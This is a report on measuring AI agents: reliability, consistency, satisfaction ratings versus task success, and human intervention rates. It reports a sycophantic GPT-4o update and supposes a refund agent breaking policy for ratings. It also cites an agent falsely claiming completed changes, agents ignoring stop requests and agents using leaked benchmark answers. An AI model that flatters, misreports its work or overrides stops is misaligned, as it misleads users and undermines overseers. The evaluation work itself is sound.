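Safety has a narrow meaning in this study: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are. Compliance, S_comp, is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity, S_harm, is 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with a violation, where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Together they give

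R_safety = 1 − (1 − S_comp) × (1 − S_harm)

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent does severe harm in 1% of its tasks, giving it a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were each 0.85, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.85 to 0.885, even though that rate of harm should have prevented its deployment. They recommend a hard constraint against any decline in safety.

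Even the separate safety score has this weakness to some degree. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 20% of tasks and one that commits high-severity violations in 5% both score 0.95. A team should also count violations separately at each level of severity. It can apply the all-attempts rule to violations too. *BARC-Bench* (2026) does this by counting a task as consistently safe only if all five attempts avoid a violation.

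The list of dimensions isn't settled. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps these four and adds recoverability and governability for systems that retain memory or act on the outside world.

### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. They used only the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

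Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in its choice of words. Agents sometimes perform best at a higher temperature, so they may be less consistent in use than the study suggests.

For the robustness tests, the researchers used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments found in real messages. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats and injected faults into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify rule violations in the traces and rate their severity, but no humans validated these ratings or the violations it identified.

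### Results by dimension

Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Consistency improved little. Outcome consistency on the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA.

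Most agents scored well on robustness when tools failed or data changed format, but the fault test was milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail about one time in ten, and an error reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls. Models differed more on paraphrased requests, with prompt robustness between 0.76 and 0.96.

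Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker solved 80.0% of tasks but had a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than chance. On τ-bench, all the agents were still severely overconfident, and for most of them, accepting only the high-confidence answers worked no better than accepting answers at random.

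Some of the improvement in calibration may come from accuracy alone. An agent that always reports 90% confidence but succeeds half the time has a calibration of 0.60 and a Brier score of 0.59. If a better model raises its success rate to 80%, these become 0.90 and 0.83, although its confidence is as uninformative as before. Accuracy can't explain all of the improvement, since Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA. Still, these metrics are less independent of capability than Rabanser and colleagues intended.

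Recent models also broke fewer rules. The commonest violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. High-severity violations were rare but still occurred.

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scales. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Many older models were already close to the maximum for robustness, which left little room for improvement. Predictability varied far more than the other two components and, as the 90% agent shows, tends to rise with accuracy. The results for individual dimensions, particularly outcome consistency and discrimination, are therefore better evidence than the gap between the two overall trends.

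### Whether capability brings reliability

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because, of two equally accurate agents, one may fail on the same tasks every time and the other on a different set each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails would need no separate measurement, since it would be perfectly consistent, but they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

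Models released since their experiment have come closer to the limit on some tests. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly in a single attempt and 97.5% correctly in all four attempts. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in data science, GPT-6 Astra's pass@k and pass^k stayed close over ten attempts on tasks with a pass/fail answer, while the gap grew large for two weaker models.

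Repeating an identical question is an easy test of reliability. When *Humanity's First Exam* required success across a family of variants, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell much further, from 87.8% on repeated questions to 63.0% across variants.

Longer tasks show larger gaps. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each one 20 times. They reset the databases before every attempt and checked the final state for missing, wrong or extra changes. The table shows their results and also includes results from two benchmarks already mentioned. The values of k differ, so only rows from the same benchmark are comparable.

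| Benchmark | Model | One attempt | All k attempts | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 20 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 20 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 20 |
| *Incident-Arena* | GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 32.8% | 5 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 26.7% | 5 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 9.3% | 5 |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 9% | 5 |
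| | GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 15% | 5 |

Capability and repeatability often improve together. On incident repair, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded about one and a half times as often as Claude Opus 5 in a single attempt, and almost three times as often in all five attempts. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on visual software, GPT-6 Astra solved 34.5% of the game tasks on all three attempts, compared with 3.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

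But on the business tasks, accuracy was a poor guide to repeatability. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-6 Astra by 7 points on a single attempt but trailed it by 16 points over 20 attempts. A company choosing by average success would have picked the less consistent model. The objection is strongest for short questions that models almost always answer correctly, and weak for the work companies usually give to agents.

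These later benchmarks mostly measure repeated success. They don't repeat the full Princeton protocol, so they can't show whether the newest models have become better at detecting their own failures.

### When variation is useful

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use, and a coding agent that tries different approaches may find a solution that a more rigid one would miss. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Users of their framework can drop the metrics for action order and action type where flexibility matters.

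It seems acceptable for an agent's steps to vary between attempts, but not its outcomes. A refund agent can look up the purchase before or after the refund policy without harming the customer, but a decision that changes from one attempt to the next is a fault even if the average result is good. An auditor who has to reconstruct each decision might still prefer a fixed sequence of steps.

Variation in outcomes helps only when an accurate check can pick out the good attempts. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore prefer Claude Opus 5.5 for users who can verify several attempts and GPT-6 Astra for users who need a single attempt to be right. If the check passes half of all wrong answers, as the judge in the refund example did, extra attempts also give wrong answers more chances to be accepted.

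### Two benchmarks and one harness each

The Princeton study used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so a change on one task moves accuracy on that benchmark by almost 4 percentage points. It also used only one harness per benchmark, and a different one could give a different reliability profile. According to Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, once the team switched to a harness that uses Claude Code, especially after the team corrected some grading errors. That result concerns accuracy, but an agent that succeeds more often will usually have a different pass^k too.

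Researchers at Princeton University found that agents in the GAIA harness could reach a file containing the correct answers, and that many went straight to websites that hosted copies. The harness also couldn't open spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that involved one. Leaked answers can distort measured consistency as well as accuracy, since an agent that finds the answer in some runs and not others looks erratic for reasons unrelated to its ability. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version of the study.

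Benchmarks of other kinds of work support the finding on consistency. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), where agents program inside a game engine, the success rate was about 31 points lower when agents had to succeed in all five attempts than when they had to succeed at least once. Coding agents in *SWE Atlas* (2026) scored two to three times lower on pass^3 (success in all three attempts) than on pass@3 (success in at least one). These benchmarks don't provide similar support for the findings on calibration and discrimination. A team that wants to use an agent's confidence to decide which cases go to staff should first test how well that confidence predicts success on its own tasks.

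## What satisfaction ratings and user feedback measure

A team that can't check every outcome can ask its customers instead. Most support products end a conversation with a request for a rating, and collecting the answers takes almost no effort. Customers also give feedback indirectly, for example when they rephrase a request, undo the agent's work or stop replying.

Users give explicit feedback through ratings, thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, surveys and complaints. Their retries, edits and return visits are behavioural signals, which the operator has to interpret. Both kinds of evidence come from people who can see only part of what the agent did.

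| Signal | Who produces it | What they can observe | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or survey | The few who answer | The conversation, and any result so far | Misses people who left; mixes service with outcome |
| Thumbs up or down | Users with a strong reaction | One reply, usually before acting on it | Favours agreeable replies |
| Complaint | Users who noticed a problem and think it worth reporting | Visible harm | Misses hidden errors and errors in the user's favour |
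| Repeated or rephrased request | Users who still want the task done | That the reply missed the point | Misses wrong answers that sound right |
| Edit or undone action | Users who check the work and can fix it | The part they inspected | Counts changes of taste as errors |
| Abandonment | Everyone who stops | Whatever they saw before stopping | Mixes people who got what they needed with people who gave up |
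| Return visit | Users with a new need or an unsolved one | Earlier results | Rewards failures that force a retry |
| Accepted suggestion | Users who saw the suggestion | The suggestion, but not its consequences | Rises with haste as well as with quality |

### Who responds

Few customers give ratings, and those who do may not resemble the rest. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) examined 8,880 support contacts at a consumer-goods company, some by chat with an automated assistant and some by telephone. Customers rated 537 of them, or 6%. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to estimate the customer's satisfaction from every transcript, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average estimate was 3.62 for the contacts that customers had rated and 2.91 for the others.

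The gap probably exists, but its size is uncertain. The researchers work for a company that sells this kind of analysis, and they could check the model's predictions only for customers who had left a rating. For those customers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual ratings.

A small difference in response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied customers can greatly distort the result. Suppose 700 of the shop's 1,000 customers are satisfied and 8% of them answer the survey, but only 3% of the 300 dissatisfied customers do. The shop receives 56 good ratings and 9 bad ones and reports that 86% of its customers are satisfied, although the true figure is 70%. Surveying ten times as many customers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias. For a product where mostly angry people respond, the survey would understate satisfaction instead.

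Behavioural signals avoid this problem, since everyone who uses the agent produces some, but they are harder to interpret. Nkoom's *Measuring what Matters*, a framework for evaluating AI home search, recommends counting how often users rephrase a search, act on a recommendation unchanged or override it. It also shows how such counts can mislead. People who used conversational search on the property site Redfin were 47% more likely to request a tour of a home, but they had chosen the new search themselves and may have been keener buyers to begin with.

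Assigning users to versions at random removes that kind of self-selection, but it doesn't help users see more of what the agent did. An undone action is fairly good evidence of a problem, since someone who undoes a refund, for example, has looked at it and found something wrong. Users who leave the refund alone or don't complain may never have looked, although a sudden rise in support tickets is a useful warning.

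### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Many teams choose between versions of an agent by having one language model play the customer and another grade the transcripts. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared such grades, and people's ratings, with whether the agent had done the task. The study ran 14 models from six providers, most at two temperature settings, which gave 25 agent configurations. It collected about 3,700 transcripts of τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks, which the benchmark scored mainly by checking the final state of the database.

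The researchers gave two LLM judges different instructions. One acted as a supervisor with access to the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and it scored whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task. The other acted as a shopper, saw only the messages a customer would see, and rated how the conversation felt. Three people also rated 150 transcripts from 1 to 7. Like the shopper, they saw only what a customer would see, and they didn't know which configuration had produced each transcript or whether the task had succeeded.

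The panel's ratings compare with the outcomes as follows, counting an average of 5 or more as satisfying:

| Panel's rating | Task failed | Task succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Lower | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All transcripts | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

Conversations that the panellists rated as satisfying were as likely to have failed as any others. The panellists agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so they weren't rating carelessly. Their ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return were no more closely related to success than their satisfaction ratings were.

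In one retail task, a customer wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to a purple, small, V-neck shirt. The agent missed one order but said it had completed the changes. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, and both judges gave the agent full marks, even though one of them, the supervisor, had access to the tool calls.

Bodhwani and colleagues chose the mix of successes and failures in their sample, so the 57.5% does not estimate how often satisfied customers leave with a failed task. When ratings are unrelated to success, the failure rate among highly rated conversations matches the failure rate of the whole sample. If the panel had been equally unable to spot failures among the shop's 800 closed refunds, 20% of which were wrong, about 20% of the refunds it liked would have been wrong too. The figure also comes from only 40 conversations, so its margin of error is about 15 points,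 which could hide a modest relation between satisfaction and success.

The supervisor judge did better than the shopper. Of the 3,700 transcripts, 40.2% had failed. The failure rate was 20.0% among those the supervisor accepted and 32.7% among those the shopper liked. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the supervisor's access to evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 played both roles, so the difference can't come from the model's ability, but it could come partly from the instructions, since only the supervisor had to judge whether the task was resolved.

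The supervisor was much less useful on the panel's 150 transcripts, where 47.6% of the runs it accepted had failed. Those transcripts appear to come from a separate set, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran under 12 configurations, four of them deliberately weakened. Part of the supervisor's success on the larger set may therefore have come from distinguishing strong models from weak ones, which is easier than distinguishing good work from bad work by the same model.

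The crippled configurations also suggest that the panel could detect replies that broke off in the middle but not actions that the agent never took. Three of them had tight limits on message length and received the three lowest average ratings. The fourth had to stop after six steps and completed no tasks, yet its average rating of 4.64 was the second highest of the twelve.

Ratings also depend on the customer's temperament. The agents succeeded 38% of the time with both anxious and sceptical simulated customers, but the two groups' satisfaction scores differed by 1.2 points out of 7. A shop's average rating could therefore change with its mix of customers, even if the agent stayed the same.

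### Ranking very different agents and similar ones

The supervisor misjudged many conversations, but its average scores put the 25 configurations in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Each configuration had about 150 transcripts on average, and success rates ranged from 28% to 87%. Averaging over that many transcripts can separate agents with such different success rates despite many individual errors, as long as the errors don't favour the worse agents. Even the shopper ordered about nine in ten of the well-separated pairs correctly.

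Averaging helps less when the agents have similar success rates. The supervisor preferred the worse agent in 27 of 87 cases (31%) when success rates differed by less than 10 points, but in only 2 of 211 when the gap was wider. An error rate of 31% is better than chance (50%), but too high to base a release on. Teams mostly compare a new version of an agent with the previous one, and their success rates are usually close.

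Some of the 31% error rate may come from the benchmark rather than the judge. Most of the benchmark's success rates had a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so it can't reliably order two agents that are a few points apart. The 95% interval for the error rate is also wide, from 12% to 50%. Averaging four judges did not help, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong. Declining to choose when two scores were close reduced the error rate to 15% on the remaining pairs.

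### How far the result applies to real customers

Language models played all the customers in GAUGE's customer-service tests. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. But when Bodhwani and colleagues repeated the GAUGE tests with a second simulator, both the satisfied failures and the ranking persisted.

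Using outside raters is a more serious limitation. The panel had instructions to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", which makes a gap between satisfaction and success more likely. The raters also had no order of their own, whereas real customers know what they wanted and sometimes find out whether they got it before they answer the survey.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, came somewhat closer to real use by having 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and then rate the conversation. The orders were invented, however, so participants had no real purchase at stake. The benchmark's pass-or-fail result was still "largely orthogonal" to how people judged the quality. Simulated customers also gave inflated ratings, and the overall score from GPT-5.1 was too high by 18% of the scale.

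Hong and Potteiger compared real customers' ratings with GPT-4.1's predictions of them. The most informative cases are the 83 chats where the prediction was off by two points or more. In 23 of these, the assistant was fluent and polite but did only part of what the customer wanted, a failure that the customers noticed and GPT-4.1, as an outside reader, missed. For example, one customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg bag of a product, and the assistant kept offering guidance instead of naming a shop. GPT-4.1 predicted a 4, and the customer gave a 1.

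In another 29 chats, the customer gave a high rating even though the problem was still unsolved at the end. One customer whose delivery was missing most of the order gave a 5 after the assistant had only recorded the details. Customers may reasonably be pleased that somebody has taken up their case, but a team would be wrong to read that 5 as a solved problem.

### Field data on satisfaction and results

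The best evidence that satisfaction can rise with performance comes from the bank Nubank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* measures satisfaction with a transactional net promoter score, for which customers rate how likely they are to recommend the service just after contacting it. In A/B tests of five agents, the score rose for all five and the self-service rate rose for four. Versions of the card-delivery agent that received fewer failing grades from LLM judges also had higher satisfaction scores. Two versions that cut the judged failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points gained about 37 points in satisfaction, and one that hardly changed the failure rate gained almost nothing.

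This result is compatible with GAUGE because it compares averages for versions that differed a lot. It provides little evidence about individual conversations, and the size of a gain in satisfaction does not reliably indicate the size of the gain in performance. The debt-management agent's score rose by 40 points while its self-service rate rose by 2.9 and its judged failures fell by 3.5. The judges also penalised long-winded replies, so some of the relation reflects the agent's style rather than its results. Nubank's team warns that an operator can raise satisfaction by transferring difficult cases to people, which leaves the agent with easier customers.

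Sales can be measured without asking anyone for a rating. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an LLM judge's scores against sales on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where parents pay for help finding partners for their adult children. The judge graded 60 sales chats on seven qualities, and 25 of the chats had led to a purchase.

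| Quality | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing | 0.35 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted score for all seven | 0.27 |

The combined score was somewhat related to sales, but less closely than two of its parts were, probably because it also included qualities that made little difference. With 60 chats, the difference between 0.27 and 0.37 could be due to chance. A team that scores its agent on several qualities should still check each one against the outcome before averaging them.

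Human staff conducted all 60 chats, so the study doesn't show that the same qualities matter when an AI agent does the selling. An earlier pilot of 14 chats did include an AI agent, which scored higher on average than the human staff but sold nothing. That comparison was unfair because the researchers had picked the human chats from completed sales. In the main study, parents' readiness to buy may have raised the sellers' scores, since a parent who is ready to buy will talk more freely and make the seller look good at discovering needs. A purchase also doesn't prove that the service suited the family.

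### Approval as a training signal: GPT-4o in April 2025

Ratings become riskier when a developer trains a model to earn them. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's responses with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, for which OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down.

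The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and rash decisions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback had probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

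Before release, the update's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it again mostly measured approval. A model that had learned to win approval would probably pass. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it was harder to detect because the measure that had become a target was also part of the final check.

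In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users later regret the consequences of bad advice, but it can't help when they never learn of those consequences. In its later account, OpenAI added a stronger safeguard by committing to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B test results look good.

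The episode concerned a chatbot's replies, but an agent trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could learn to please users through costlier actions. A refund agent, for example, might grant refunds that the shop's policy forbids because customers would rate it more highly.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are most useful for measuring things that customers know better than anyone else, such as whether the agent treated them well. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that, in tests of an agent that handles distressed customers, automated grading agreed with human ratings 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

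Asking customers for a rating is a better way to measure satisfaction than inferring it from their wording. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) examined 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform. One customer wrote civilly about a refund that would not go through and thanked the agent, then gave a rating of 1 with the comment "too convoluted". GPT-5.4's estimates of satisfaction matched the ratings better than its tone labels did, but each method identified only about 30% of the customers who gave low ratings.

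Customers also know how much effort a task took. A database check passes a refund whether it needed one message or six. Counting messages in the trace helps, but it misses the half hour a customer spent looking for an order number. In Hong and Potteiger's survey data, GPT-4.1's estimates of effort correlated only weakly (−0.26) with how easy customers said the contact had been.

Comments can reveal problems that the success check was not designed to find. GPT-5.4 classified 62% of Potteiger's conversations as ones where the customer was satisfied but had reported a specific problem. One customer asked how to delete a duplicate campaign and where to find the sharing tab. The support worked and the customer gave a 5, but the website's menu was still confusing.

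In a survey, the team can ask separately whether the problem is solved, how much effort it took and how the agent treated the customer. Trust needs its own questionnaire. The team can then compare the answers with an outcome check on the same contacts. Customers may give a correct result a low rating because the reply was rude, the process was slow or they dislike the policy. When they rate a failed result highly, they usually haven't found the mistake yet, and someone should fix it before they do.

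## How often people intervene

Customers usually rate an agent after it has finished, while people who work alongside it can also refuse an action, stop it halfway or do the job themselves. Most of these acts leave an entry in the log, so an intervention rate is easy to calculate. The rate can fall because the agent has improved or because people have stopped checking its work.

### Kinds of intervention

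An intervention is any act by which a person approves, stops, corrects, redirects or takes over an agent's work. An escalation is the agent's own decision to stop and ask, or to hand the work over. With the shop's refund agent, they might look like this:

| Kind | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or refusal | Before an action | A staff member approves a refund of $90 |
| Interruption | While the agent is working | A staff member stops the agent as it opens the wrong order |
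| Correction | After a turn, before the task is over | A staff member tells the agent to apply the holiday returns policy |
| Takeover | At any point | A staff member finishes the refund by hand |
| Repair | After the agent has finished | A staff member reverses a wrong refund the next day |
| Escalation | When the agent chooses | The agent passes a disputed claim to staff |

A team should count approvals, refusals and repairs separately. An approval takes seconds, while a repair may take an hour and usually comes after a customer has noticed the mistake. Approvals need a separate count from refusals because an agent that must ask before every refund will accumulate approvals however good it is.

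A product's design determines which kinds of intervention are possible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take control of the work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over. If a product doesn't let users take over, a log with no takeovers isn't evidence that they were content.

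Some interventions fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of problems between people and agents, includes cases where the user regains control only after the agent has done damage, and cases where the agent continues after the user presses stop. A team should therefore log both when a person tried to stop the agent and when it stopped.

People also intervene when nothing has gone wrong. According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), users may change what the system does to gain an advantage, or may alter an input just to see how the system reacts.

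### One log, five rates

To convert a count of interventions into a rate, a team has to choose a unit, such as the turn or the session. In a coding agent, a turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does before it stops, and a session is one continuous conversation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average.

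Suppose a team has a log like that, with 100 sessions, 400 turns and 4,000 actions. The agent worked on 80 tasks for a total of ten hours, and people interrupted it 36 times. The team then installs a faster version that does more before it stops. It completes the same 80 tasks in six hours, with 100 sessions, 200 turns, 4,000 actions and 24 interruptions.

| Interruptions per | Old version | New version |
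|---|---|---|
| 100 actions | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 turns | 9 | 12 |
| Session | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Hour | 3.6 | 4.0 |

People interrupted a third less often for the same amount of work, but two of the five rates went up. The rate per turn rose because turns became longer, and the rate per hour rose because the agent became faster. The rate per task is usually the safest for comparing versions, since the task is the only unit that doesn't depend on how the agent works. Approvals are an exception, and are better measured per request, because people can only refuse actions the agent asks them to approve.

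An average per task also doesn't show how the interventions are distributed. The old version's 36 interventions could have occurred in 36 different tasks or in six very difficult ones, so the team should also report the share of tasks that needed no intervention.

A simple count of interventions gives a single click the same weight as an hour of manual work. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people working with agents that browse websites, uses three measures that distinguish them. Intervention intensity is the number of steps the person took divided by the number the agent took. Normalised position is how far into the run the person's steps came, on average. Handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more step. If the agent takes eight steps, the person takes four and the agent takes eight more, the intensity is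 4 / 16 = 0.25, the position is just past the middle, and the intervention counts as a handback. A falling handback rate may mean that users are giving up on the agent and finishing the work themselves.

### Why a lower rate can mean more errors

For interventions meant to fix errors, a person has to notice the error and then decide to act. The total is therefore

interventions = errors × chance of noticing × chance of acting + interventions without an error

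where the last term covers false alarms, changes of plan and experiments.

Suppose an agent makes errors in 200 of 1,000 tasks. People notice 60% of these and act on 90% of those they notice, which gives 108 interventions. They also intervene 42 times for other reasons, for a total of 150. The next table shows two ways the total could fall to 96.

| | At first | Agent improves | People look less |
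|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an error | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of noticing | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of acting | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Interventions on errors | 108 | 54 | 54 |
| Other interventions | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| All interventions | 150 | 96 | 96 |
| Errors nobody corrected | 92 | 46 | 146 |

The intervention rate drops from 15% to 9.6% in both cases, but the number of uncorrected errors halves in one and rises by more than half in the other. An evaluator who had only the intervention log could not distinguish the two cases.

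Auditing a sample of the tasks where nobody intervened can show whether the agent has improved or people have stopped looking for errors. If each intervention falls on a different task, auditors would find errors in about 11% of the untouched tasks at first, then in 5% if the agent has improved or 16% if people have stopped looking. A team can also estimate how likely reviewers are to notice an error by planting known errors and counting how many they catch.

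The chance that people intervene when they notice an error can also change. Staff who are behind on their work may let a small error pass, and an awkward stop button has a similar effect. A team that makes its agent easier to interrupt should expect the intervention rate to rise, which would be good because people would be stopping errors they used to let pass.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

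The largest published study of interventions is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

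Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it shows why counting only interruptions misses some interventions. When a new user would refuse a mistaken action at the approval stage, an experienced user would either interrupt the agent later or not intervene at all.

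The rise from 5% to 9% is weaker evidence of active monitoring than it seems, for two reasons. Experienced users may simply have longer turns. In Anthropic's later study, each prompt set off about five actions in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about twelve where the user seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users differed by as much, interruptions would have gone from 1.0 to 0.75 per 100 actions, which is a fall. (Expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, so this only shows how much the unit could matter.)

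The other reason is selection, since the heaviest users may have differed from everyone else from the start. The data on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that these users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Given the higher success rate, interventions more likely fell because the agent made fewer errors (the middle column of the table above) than because people stopped checking its work. The evidence is indirect, though, because Claude judged both difficulty and success, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

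The internal figures are also far higher than the public ones, which come to about 0.36 interruptions per session (nine per 100 turns, at four turns a session). Either the staff's sessions were much longer or "intervention" covered much more than interruptions.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the agent's own stops in 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

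| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
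| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The first two reasons for interrupting account for about half of the interruptions and suggest a fault in the agent's work, or at least a gap in its knowledge. The other three account for 19% in total and can occur without any error. A team that treated every interruption as a failure would wrongly include cases where a satisfied user stopped the agent after getting enough help.

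The agent asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that a count of questions doesn't measure whether they came at the right moments.

All of this evidence comes from one provider, and mostly from one programming product, where people can test the output before they release it. Claude generated the classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying sessions. In a separate sample of tool calls by other companies' agents, Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones as having some human involvement. Manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats those figures as upper limits.

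### An outside check and a new default

Stanford researchers have since published data from outside Anthropic. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publicly log their work with coding agents. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, which is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The intervention rate is therefore about 5% or about 50%, depending on whether these later objections count. An LLM identified the objections, and the users were developers who were early adopters, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

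Even with an intervention rate of 50%, an LLM judge gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Two human annotators gave similar scores on a sample of 100 sessions. Frequent correction seems to be an ordinary part of working with a coding agent, rather than a sign that the agent failed.

Repairs were another large part of the work. Only 59% of the code the agents wrote survived into the version the developer saved. People deleted about 30% of the agents' code, and a count of interruptions would not include those deletions.

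The two sources disagree on whether Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, but in the Stanford data it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising and don't explain it. The users were different, and the Stanford data run to September 2026, so newer versions of the agent may ask less. Neither figure is a safe basis for judging how readily the agent asks until someone applies one definition to both datasets.

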